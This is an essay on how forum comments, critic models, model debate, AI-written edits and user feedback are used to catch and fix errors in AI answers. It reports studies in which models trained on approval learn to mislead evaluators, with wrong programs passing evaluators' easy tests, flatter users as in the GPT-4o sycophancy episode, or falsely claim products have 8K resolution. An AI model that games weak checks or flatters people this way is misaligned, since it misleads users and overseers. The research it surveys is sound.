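In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a critic model at Meta partly on replies from Stack Exchange and 16 question-and-answer sections of Reddit. Each training example had a question, an answer and a critique of the answer. Most replies on these sites are not critiques, so the researchers needed a way to find the ones that are.

They kept a reply if it contained a phrase such as "wrong", "disagree" or "you're right", or if the author had edited the answer afterwards. They then used votes to remove replies that were probably mistaken. A reply that called an answer wrong needed a score above 2 and higher than the answer's score. They also kept only the highest-scoring reply on each post and dropped anything containing a web address.

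The warning under A would not have passed the filter. It contains none of the listed phrases, nobody edited A, and it would have needed a score of at least 31. A link to the library's release notes would also have ruled it out. So the filter favors comments about faults that many readers noticed, and it can remove comments for containing evidence. Some comments about changing software did pass. Under an answer that said there were no plans for Internet Explorer to support rounded corners beyond version 8, a commenter objected that version 9 was supposed to support them.

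The researchers added 1,317 critiques by paid annotators, for a total of about 8,000 examples. In 2023, this was enough to make Shepherd, a small model, competitive with ChatGPT, which was then based on GPT-3.5. Human judges preferred Shepherd's critiques 49.6% of the time. Shepherd gave more very helpful suggestions than ChatGPT, but it was also wrong more often about whether the answer was correct. Adding more of the annotators' critiques improved Shepherd, so the forum replies alone were not enough.

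### Critics trained on planted bugs

OpenAI had trained critics before this. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critique. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, then trained CriticGPT, a critic for code based on GPT-4. They used a method that they call tampering:

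1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote for a real request and adds a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug, as if reporting it in a code review.
3. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. If it doesn't, the contractor makes the bug harder to find.
4. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code and notes which ones found the bug.
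5. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score highly.

The planted bug gives contractors something to check the critiques against. Without one, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, even at finding natural bugs.

CriticGPT found substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes over each piece of code. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. (McAleese and colleagues show the detection rates only in charts, without stating the numbers.)

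The charts also show how often critiques contained an invented problem or a trivial complaint. Critiques written by people did so least often and ChatGPT's most often. CriticGPT's fell in between, at a rate the researchers call "still quite high". In one critique, CriticGPT correctly warned that a program could be tricked into opening files outside a permitted folder, but also complained that the program opened files only for reading, though nobody had asked for it to do more.

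A longer critique is more likely to contain both the real bug and a false one. To control this, the researchers had the model produce 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticized

A larger λ gives longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also more false ones. The researchers did not know which value would be best for training an assistant. When people edited the model's critiques, they found about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer false ones, mostly because they deleted some of its comments.

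CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, contractors looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. This is good evidence that the critic finds errors people miss, but the two figures are not fully comparable. The 24% seems to come only from answers where the critic reported a problem, and some contractors may have believed incorrect critiques.

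The method helped least with code that people had the most trouble judging for themselves. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming contest problem was correct, without running them. An early critic made no significant difference. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems correctly, and the critic could not find the bugs in the wrong solutions.

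Planted bugs also differ from natural ones. CriticGPT learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A contractor could plant the fault in A only if they already knew about version 3.

### Critics since 2025

Companies now use critics in everyday programming. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, August 2025) announced that Google's coding agent Jules would put every change through a critic before showing it to the user. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that succeeded CriticGPT at OpenAI and is built into the coding model Codex. By October 2025, this reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI.

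CriticGPT had access to only one short piece of code. The newer reviewer can search the whole project and run programs, and in tests with GPT-5 this helped it find more of the serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. It could in principle catch the fault in A by reading the library's documentation.

Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Write p for the chance that a comment is right, S for what it saves if so, V for the cost of checking it, and F for the further harm of a false alarm. A comment is worth posting if

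pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

which means that p must be above (V + F)/(S + F). Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. If the bug would cost an hour, the comment is worth posting when it has a chance of more than 21% of being right. If the bug would cost 10 minutes, the threshold is 75%. A comment that saves only 5 minutes is never worth more than it costs. This is one reason to report a doubtful security hole but not a doubtful typing error.

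OpenAI uses a different checker to reward models during training. It flags more possible errors, because a false alarm there doesn't interrupt anyone. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against such a checker may learn to write overly cautious or stylized code.

In deployment, programmers changed their code after about half of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. To estimate that, the researchers tested it on problems that people had already confirmed, so the test can't count bugs that nobody has found. The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. With less computation, though, its performance dropped faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people, which is worrying if models write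 most of the code.

Other researchers have trained critics on problems with known answers, rewarding them for correctly judging whether an answer is right. This reward can make a large difference. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model trained only to imitate examples of criticism marked 4% of its own answers wrong, when 27% were. After training that also rewarded accurate criticism, it marked 21% wrong, when 29% were. These totals are close, but they don't show how many of the answers it marked wrong were actually wrong.

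Developers can also adjust how readily a critic finds fault. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) tried a reward of 0.8 for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and 0.6 for correctly passing a right one. If the critic thinks an answer has a chance w of being wrong, rejecting it pays when

0.8w > 0.6(1 − w)

or when w is above 43%, instead of 50% with equal rewards. As expected, the answers that the critic passed were more often right, but it also passed fewer of the right ones.

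High accuracy figures for critics can depend on which critiques were checked. In *Critique-RL* (2025), GPT-4o checked 600 critiques against the correct solutions and found that 96.2% were right about whether the answer was correct. But the researchers had chosen only critiques that helped a model turn a wrong answer into a right one. Every original answer was therefore wrong, so the sample couldn't include any critiques that found fault with a right answer.

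Planting errors is still common too. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trains one version of a small critic on errors that simple rules insert into answers about tables. Using rules is much cheaper than paying contractors, but the critic may learn to find only the kinds of error the rules produce.

### Debate between models

On a forum, an answer's author can reply to a comment. A's author might say that the danger only matters for files from strangers, and the commenter might respond that many programs load files their users have downloaded. This exchange may help a reader who can't judge the warning on its own.

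Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar exchange between models in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models defend different answers to a question and take turns making arguments and attacking each other's. A person or a weaker model then picks the winner, which is rewarded in training. The idea depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If one model claims that no settings file can make a program run hidden code, the other can refute it by producing a single file that does, which the judge can test.

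In their first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing them. This shows the idea can work in a game, though pixels cannot be false the way arguments can.

Most later tests used multiple-choice questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues found that human judges answered 88% of such questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one. Model judges answered 76% and 48% correctly. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive, which eased the worry that skilled debaters would mostly mislead them. But the judges could see which quotations from the story were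 genuine, so some of the improvement came from reliable evidence.

McAleese and colleagues call this a "toy setting", and the results are less impressive elsewhere. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with having a single model argue for an answer that may be wrong. Debate was better on every kind of task. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, including code, the results were mixed.

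In theory, a dishonest debater can also build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater may then know that the conclusion is false but have no single step to attack. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Georgios Piliouras and Irving proposed rules in 2025 under which an honest debater could still win, but their proof relies on assumptions about how stable the arguments are. For code, running a test is often simpler than holding a long debate.

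Debate also gives a model no incentive to concede, since the model wins by defending its side. A forum author can admit a mistake and fix it. *ReCrit* (2026) is closer to the forum case, since it trains models to accept valid criticism without abandoning correct answers.

### Rewards for finding fault

Forum commenters have often run into the problem themselves. Askers alone wrote 45.2% of the comments that Zhang and colleagues counted, and many had just tried the code. Commenters also post under usernames, so others can reply to them or look at what else they have written.

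Someone who reports an error in a comment gains very little from it. The person whose correction reached a score of 1,135 received no reputation for it, while 376 upvotes on the faulty answer would have brought its author 3,760 points. The only formal rewards for commenting were badges, such as one for ten comments with a score of at least 5. Commenters therefore have little reason to invent faults or to report real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving points for informative comments, but warn that people might then post worthless ones to collect points.

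Critic models are already in this position, because training rewards them for comments a judge approves of, and the judge may be unable to check the comments. When Wang and colleagues tested Shepherd, one answer blamed the body odor of elderly people on a chemical called nonenal. A critique changed this to nonanal. A reader without a background in chemistry could easily take this for a careful correction, but researchers have linked both substances to the smell.

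Using a stronger model as the judge did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 to score critiques from 1 to 7, where 4 or more meant that the critique was right about whether the answer was correct. People gave an average of 2.9 to critiques by Alpaca, a small model that praised almost everything, while GPT-4 gave them an average of 4.7. A critic trained on GPT-4's scores would therefore have been rewarded for approving wrong answers.

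Known answers and planted bugs make judging easier, but rewarding only the verdict leaves the critic's reason unchecked. A critic that rejects A because of a badly chosen variable name would get the same reward as one that explains the danger in version 3. Planted bugs work better than known answers here because raters can see whether the critique describes the right fault, but raters still have to decide whether its other complaints are real.

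With code, developers could also ask the critic for a test that fails. For A, this would be a settings file with a harmless hidden command that version 3 of the library would run. A judge could confirm the result without understanding the library. Many forum commenters already do something similar when they paste the exact error message they got.

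## Edits that repair answers

The comment under Answer A helps only the people who read it. If someone edited A to use a safer function, the fix would reach everyone who copies the code after that. Many answers on Stack Overflow never get this kind of edit, even after a comment explains what to change. Language models can now write the edits, but other models are often poor at judging whether an edit fixed the problem.

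### Who checks an edit

If the commenter who discovered the danger in A didn't have enough reputation to edit it directly, two reviewers would have to approve her suggested edit. According to the FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, where members discuss how the sites work, A's author could also approve or reject it alone.

Reviewers compare the post before and after the edit, so they only need to check what has changed. But they may not know the library, and Stack Overflow's *How do I use the Suggested edits queue?* describes a fairly narrow job. Under this guidance for the private version of the site that companies use, suggested edits should focus on grammar, spelling and formatting and keep the author's original intent. A reviewer might therefore approve a note that A is only for versions before 3, but reject an edit that replaces A with a different function, because that amounts to a different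 answer.

Someone who finds the warning under A can check the revision history to see whether anybody changed the line after the warning was posted. If so, the warning may no longer apply. If she still uses version 2, she can also find the old line in the history. A member who thinks the edit was a mistake can restore the earlier version.

Edits are common, but many have little to do with repair. *SOTorrent* (2018), which introduced a dataset of post version histories, reports that people had edited 36.1% of posts at least once, and that 44.1% of the edits changed a single line. Some people edit to collect badges. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) summarizes an analysis of about 2.4 million answers, which found that members made far more revisions on the days they earned a badge. Other members were more likely to undo those revisions, often because of bad formatting or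 incorrect changes.

### How often answers get repaired

An answer is obsolete if it no longer works or is no longer advisable because the software has changed. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found 52,177 answers with comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They checked a sample by hand and estimated that about three quarters of these answers were actually obsolete.

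In 58.4% of cases, the comment pointing out that an answer was obsolete came within 24 hours of the answer, so the answer was probably already obsolete when posted. In one thread, a commenter pointed out within two minutes that a function was obsolete, and the author, who apparently hadn't known, updated his answer. The true share of answers that were obsolete when posted could be lower than 58.4%, because most comments come soon after an answer appears, and an answer that goes out of date years later may never get one.

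The researchers then read 669 answers they had confirmed as obsolete. People had updated 20.5% of them, and in 6.3% of cases someone had added a new answer. This happened an average of 118 days after the comment. In the full set, the researchers found no case where the asker had moved the accepted mark to a better answer.

The search method probably makes the 20.5% figure too low. To avoid questions about obsolete software, the researchers dropped a thread if the keyword found in a comment also appeared in the question or any answer. If a comment called an answer "outdated" and someone then added "outdated since version 3" to the top of that answer, the repair would remove the thread from the data.

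A second count in the same study avoids this problem. It covers answers that mention RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. Newer RFCs had replaced those mentioned in 10,793 answers, and people had updated only 611 of these answers, or 5.7%. (Some of the others may not have needed it, since an answer can mention an old standard and still give good advice.)

The researchers found that 63.8% of the obsolete answers they read still worked on older software. Likewise, the line in A still works on version 2. Often the best repair is to keep the old method, say which versions it applies to, and add the newer one.

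In 44.8% of the cases that Zhang and colleagues read, the comments already contained an updated solution, so someone only had to copy it into the answer. But the answer's author noticed the problem in just 24.3% of cases, and someone who had never taken part in the thread before noticed it in 38.2%. *Towards Better Answers* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) quotes an author who invited others to update his obsolete answer: "I honestly would, but I don't have the time."

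Requests for other kinds of change succeed more often. According to Mai and colleagues, a 2019 study by Soni and Nadi found that only 4.6% of comments led to an update, but that people ignored only 27.5% of the comments that called for one. The first figure is low mainly because most comments don't ask for a change. If every request was either ignored or carried out, about 6% of comments were requests.

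In *A Study of Update Request Comments in Stack Overflow Answer Posts*, Sheikhaei, Tian and Wang (2023) used a much broader definition of a request, which includes asking for more details. They read 1,221 comments on 384 answers and counted about half as requests. People addressed 55.3% of these requests within 24 hours, but 36.5% were still unaddressed after a year. The common estimate that about a third of actionable comments go unaddressed comes from this study.

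The two figures mean that people addressed only 8.2% of requests between the first day and the end of the first year. A request still open after a day therefore had about an 18% chance of being addressed within the year. Authors are probably still paying attention on the first day and have little reason to return later.

Votes did not separate requests from other comments, but a program that Sheikhaei and colleagues trained did so with about 90% accuracy. The site could probably use such a program to draw attention to open requests.

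### Old figures

Most of these studies describe the site as it was years ago. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) used newer data to repeat six studies on the security of code posted on the site. Four gave significantly different results that no longer supported the original conclusions.

Researchers in one of the four studies used data from December 2018 to examine whether revisions make C and C++ code safer. They correctly recorded that one piece of code from January 2013 had three weaknesses and that nobody had edited it. By July 2020, someone had fixed two of the three, and more than 350 of the study's examples had changed in some way. But the newer data had a larger proportion of vulnerable C and C++ code, so individual repairs didn't mean that the site as a whole was getting safer.

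Both studies with stable results examined the misuse of encryption functions in Java. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few people have the expertise to find and fix such mistakes. They recommend treating the site's data as a time series, so that a reader can tell a lasting problem from a passing one.

They did not repeat any of the studies of repair rates above, and those rates could have risen or fallen since. Zhang and colleagues used data from August 2017, and people have had years since then to fix those answers. But the forum is now much less active, so an answer that goes out of date today may stay uncorrected for longer.

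### Repairs written by models

If people lack the time to turn comments into edits, a model could do it for them. Mai and colleagues built SOUP, a two-stage system that updates Java code in answers.

The first stage collects examples of good repairs. Two annotators read 5,000 comments, each paired with the next edit to the code. They counted a pair as valid if the edit made every change requested in the comment and no others, and 1,356 pairs qualified. The researchers trained a model on these judgments and used it to search the full collection of about 305,000 pairs, which included the original 5,000. It labeled 78,317 as valid, and a test suggests that about 81% of those labels are right. On the same test, the model found 74% of the valid pairs, while Tang and Nadi's method, which looks for shared code terms, found 12.6%.

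In the second stage, a model learned from these pairs to rewrite code in response to a comment. Its output matched the human edit exactly 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for ChatGPT, which was then based on GPT-3.5 and had no such training. An exact match is a strict standard because different edits can do the same thing. The researchers read 38 valid cases where the model's output differed from the human edit and judged 7 of the model's edits to be equally good.

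SOUP did best when a comment proposed a specific change, and worse when the comment only described a weakness. The warning under A would be one of the harder cases, because it explains the danger without naming a safer function.

The researchers also submitted 50 of SOUP's edits to Stack Overflow without telling reviewers that a model had written them, although the site bans AI-generated content. Reviewers accepted 21 (42%). One accepted edit changed a program that reported success to the operating system after failing, in an answer that nobody had edited since July 2012. The researchers had picked the 50 comments behind these edits by hand from 2,175 candidates, so the acceptance rate would probably be lower for comments chosen at random.

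### AUTOCOMBAT

SOUP handles one comment and one block of code at a time, and leaves the surrounding explanation unchanged. In January 2026, *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* presented AUTOCOMBAT, a browser extension that reads all the comments under an answer, consults the question if necessary, and rewrites both text and code.

To test this approach, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers that had both comments and edits. Two annotators sorted the comments into requests that people had carried out, requests that they hadn't, and general remarks. The researchers then removed the requests that nobody had carried out, because these had no human revision to compare with. This left 790 answers.

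Four models, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA-4 Maverick, first picked out the requests in the comments and then rewrote the answers. GPT-5 found at least 96% of the requests, but in threads with six or more comments it also flagged about two thirds of the general remarks as requests. DeepSeek found between 80% and 92% and wrongly flagged fewer remarks in long threads. Its rewrites were generally the closest to the human revisions, so AUTOCOMBAT uses DeepSeek.

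Under the rewriting instructions, the model must not judge whether a comment is technically correct: "Even if a suggested change appears incorrect, apply it". If two comments conflict, the model must follow the later one. These rules keep the model from adding its own ideas, which makes its version easier to compare with the human one, but the experiment therefore tests compliance more than correctness. If someone had replied to the warning under A that the danger was exaggerated and the old line should stay, AUTOCOMBAT would have to keep the line.

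The benchmark leaves out much of this risk because it contains only requests that people chose to carry out. They may have ignored some other requests because the comments were wrong.

In one of the paper's examples, an answer explained how to flip an image with the style rule `scale(-1, 1)`, where the first number multiplies the width and the second the height. A commenter proposed adding `scale(-1, 0)` for the Opera browser. Multiplying the height by 0 makes the image disappear, but the paper describes DeepSeek's copying of the proposed lines as correct.

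Another example is a program that adds 25 terms with alternating signs. A commenter said it worked for 25 terms but would give the wrong signs for 24. AUTOCOMBAT's version, which the paper presents as a correction, reverses every sign for 25 terms. If x is 1, the original gives about 0.71 and the new version gives about −0.71.

The researchers mainly measured similarity to the human revision. One measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and identical texts score 1. DeepSeek scored 0.82 for answers with one comment and 0.68 for those with six or more. These scores are hard to interpret because many edits affect only one line, so an unchanged answer could also score well.

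The human revision isn't always right either. The paper reproduces a human-revised Java answer, meant to check for two odd numbers, that would not compile because it never gives its counter a starting value. DeepSeek's version had the same structure, and the researchers rated it as fully preserving the answer's intent. Overall, 88.1% of AUTOCOMBAT's revisions got this rating, but the rating only means that a revision has the same goal as the human one.

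On answers with a single block of code, AUTOCOMBAT scored 0.83 on ROUGE-L and SOUP scored 0.53. But SOUP used an older model trained to respond to one comment, and in this test it received all the comments at once.

The researchers also surveyed 58 practitioners, who each rated two revised answers. Of these, 84.5% said they were likely to use or recommend the tool. This suggests that they found it convenient, but the survey didn't require anyone to run the code, and over half of them had three years' experience or less. Some asked for a feature to check whether the comments were accurate.

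### Feedback from chat users

People who use AI assistants also point out errors, but their corrections usually stay in a private chat. Developers could learn from these corrections, although some earlier research found them too noisy to be very useful. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback was useful, but that the models used as judges did not detect this.

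The study used 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained about, questioned or corrected an answer. A model filtered out matters of taste, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and later saying that it should be vegan. Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, then revised each answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, read the feedback and decided whether each revision had resolved the issue. With feedback, the share of revisions that resolved the issue rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

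The same judge then compared the two revisions of each answer, this time without seeing the feedback. It preferred the revision made without feedback more often, by 55% to 33% for the large model and 52% to 35% for the small one. The judge could reasonably prefer that revision if both had fixed the problem and it was better in other ways, so the researchers looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had resolved the issue and the other had not.

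The table shows the judge's choices in those cases and in a second experiment, in which the researchers planted the errors themselves. The remaining cases were ties.

| Source of the errors | Model that revised | Cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer | Judge preferred the unfixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Large | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Real conversations | Small | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% |
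| Planted | Large | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% |
| Planted | Small | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% |

The figures for real conversations are less certain than they look. "Fixed" means that the judge rated the revision as addressing the feedback, which a model given the feedback will tend to do. A revision that followed a user's mistaken feedback would also count as fixed. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore have been good decisions.

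Human checks also gave these labels little support. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On 63 real cases, kappa was only 0.24. For example, if the person and the judge each called 80% of revisions successful, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would raise that to only 76%.

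The planted errors are better evidence. The researchers took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had a model insert four kinds of error. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command deleted every account. Kappa was 0.81 on this data. Feedback raised the rate of fixed errors from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 49.2% to 80.8% for the small one. The judge still chose an unfixed answer over a fixed one in 39% of the relevant cases for the large model.

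The most detailed feedback helped most. When the small model learned only that its answer was wrong, much as it would from a downvote, it fixed 59.5% of the errors. Pointing out the problem raised this to about 66%, and explaining how to fix the problem raised it to 80.8%.

### Why the judge missed the repairs

When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It was much less accurate when the two answers also differed in other ways. In revisions made without feedback, a larger share of the changes were to tone, length and formatting, and the researchers think these changes affected the judge's choices.

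Models also seem worse at judging revisions when they can't fix the error themselves. The large model judged pairs of revisions by the small one, where only the revision made with feedback was right. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. The small model was right 67.6% of the time when judging its own revisions, compared with 80.8% for the large model.

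This doesn't happen with every model. In a smaller test on about 400 planted errors, a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, did the revising. Feedback raised the share of errors it fixed only from 48.5% to 54.7%, but the judge preferred the fixed answer in 95.2% of the relevant cases. There are also no human ratings of which revision was better overall, because people found the long answers too hard to compare.

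These results are a warning for any oversight pipeline (the checks that decide what a model is rewarded for) that uses models to grade corrections. Suppose a developer turned the judge's choices into preference pairs and dropped the ties. Among pairs from the planted cases in the table, about 42% would favor the unfixed answer for the large model and about 18% for the small model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on such pairs, but they expect the same bias to affect training.

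In the invented example, a user might tell an assistant that Answer A's line has been unsafe since version 3. One revision replaces the line, and another keeps it but adds headings and a clearer explanation. A judge without this information could easily choose the revision that keeps the unsafe line. Showing the judge the user's message would help it check whether a revision did what the user asked, but it would need other evidence, such as the library's documentation or a test, to check whether the user was right.

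Forum reviewers have an advantage here because they see what an edit changed instead of having to choose between two complete rewrites. A developer could copy this by asking for the smallest change that addresses the feedback and having the judge compare the edited answer with the original before any model improves the style. The judge's accuracy on answers that differed only in the error suggests this might work, at least for errors the judge can recognize.

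## Feedback after the answer has been tried

The best evidence about whether a coding answer works often comes from running it, and forum readers can do that before they vote or comment. In the invented thread, the asker ran Answer A's line within the hour, and the warning about version 3 came two years later, after the library had changed. A rater in single-turn training usually has a few minutes to compare two answers and no settings file to test them on, so she judges mostly by how they read. Many forum voters also only read the answers, but the asker has a broken program and a reason to try the fix.

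### Errors that readers miss

In an early comparison of the two sources, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked each answer sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer, documentation and other sources, and found at least one error in 52% of the answers. Of the code errors, 48% were faulty logic, 39% were misused library functions, and only 2% were syntax errors, which show up as soon as someone runs the code.

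The error rate was 47% for questions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 58% for later ones, probably because the model had seen less text about newer problems. The study gives no error rate for human answers, because it used the accepted ones as part of its standard for judging correctness. It also counts an answer with one wrong sentence the same as one that is wrong throughout.

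Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, most of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The participants could run code and search the web, but not Stack Overflow. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time.

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so choosing among its answers at random would have produced a wrong one about 63% of the time. With so few choices, the difference could be chance. But there is no sign that participants preferred ChatGPT's answers because they were right. Several mentioned the thorough explanations and the polite, textbook-like style.

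All 12 participants ran code from at least one answer, but they still missed errors. They tended to miss them when checking required running the code in a proper editor or reading long documentation. In 20 minutes they got through about five questions with two answers each, or roughly two minutes per answer, whereas an asker on the forum can spend an afternoon testing one.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date. On *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), a later test of factual programming questions, a version of GPT-4o averaged 46.7% and the newer o3 averaged 61.2%. The test is too different for these scores to be compared with the 52%, and both models are now old too. Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be no easier to notice.

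### Training on what evaluators approve

Training can make errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training with a reward model based on people's judgments. Evaluators judged outputs from each model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

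One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one learned from judgments of similar arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. Evaluators had three minutes per answer. A second model wrote programs for difficult exercises. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

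| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models barely became more accurate. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. On programs, evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's output, spending 558 seconds on average, up from 540, and writing slightly more tests.

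The reward for programs explains much of that result. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its exercise. Exercises had 34 tests on average. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, so evaluators found it harder to spot the fault by reading and relied more on their tests.

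In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but did not pass all of the evaluator's tests.

The programming result is therefore evidence about weak tests as much as about human judgment. It also rests on only ten evaluators and barely reached statistical significance. Models rewarded for real correctness instead became more accurate and misled people far less often. The models need not have intended to mislead anyone, since training favored programs that passed easy tests, including some with errors that easy tests don't reveal.

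### Approval from real users

Users of an assistant have real problems and can try its advice before they rate it, but they can also press thumbs-up right after reading the reply, when they know only whether they like it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable replies. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

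Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction. OpenAI had trained the model partly on quick approval and then tested it partly by collecting more quick approval, so the test was likely to miss the same problems as the reward.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. In its first statement, the company admitted more directly that it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*.

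Users of Anthropic's assistant Claude show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users rated, these received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also found users who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude and quickly regretted it. Severe cases were rare, and the problem was concentrated in subjects like relationships and health. With code, a user who liked an answer may change their mind within minutes, after seeing an error message.

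Quick votes can depend on how an answer appears on the screen. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users judged the same answers more harshly when the text appeared all at once than when it appeared gradually.

A developer could learn more from users' feedback by recording when it arrives and what came before it. A thumbs-down an hour after the answer, when the user has already pasted in an error message, is much better evidence about the code than a thumbs-up after five seconds.

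### Simulated consequences

Instead of waiting for real consequences, a developer can simulate them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing evaluators a plausible outcome before they judge an answer. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

The reasoning is easiest to see in a simplified form. Suppose a user would give advice a rating of G if it worked and F if it failed. After reading it, she thinks it has a chance b of working, while the real chance is p. Her average ratings before and after trying the advice would be roughly

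before: b × G + (1 − b) × F

after: p × G + (1 − p) × F

Suppose G is 5 and F is 1. A cautious answer that works 80% of the time but leaves her only 70% confident gets a rating of 3.8 before she tries it and an average of 4.2 afterwards. A boastful answer that works half the time but leaves her 95% confident gets 4.8 before and 3.0 afterwards. Training on the early ratings would favor the boastful answer. An assistant can raise b by sounding more certain, without giving the better advice needed to raise p.

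Even if a simulator's estimate of p is wrong, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating, as long as the simulator's input doesn't include the exaggeration. But the assistant could still learn the simulator's mistakes. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicted that A's line was safe in version 3, it would reward the line.

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a shopping assistant:

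1. A simulated customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the assistant about three products.
2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out that the television isn't 8K.
4. The same language model, acting as the evaluator, compares two such conversations with their outcomes and picks the better one.
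5. The assistant trains on these preference pairs in the usual way.

When trained on immediate ratings, the assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Satisfaction rose during training, but the value customers got fell. Both rose when the ratings took simulated outcomes into account.

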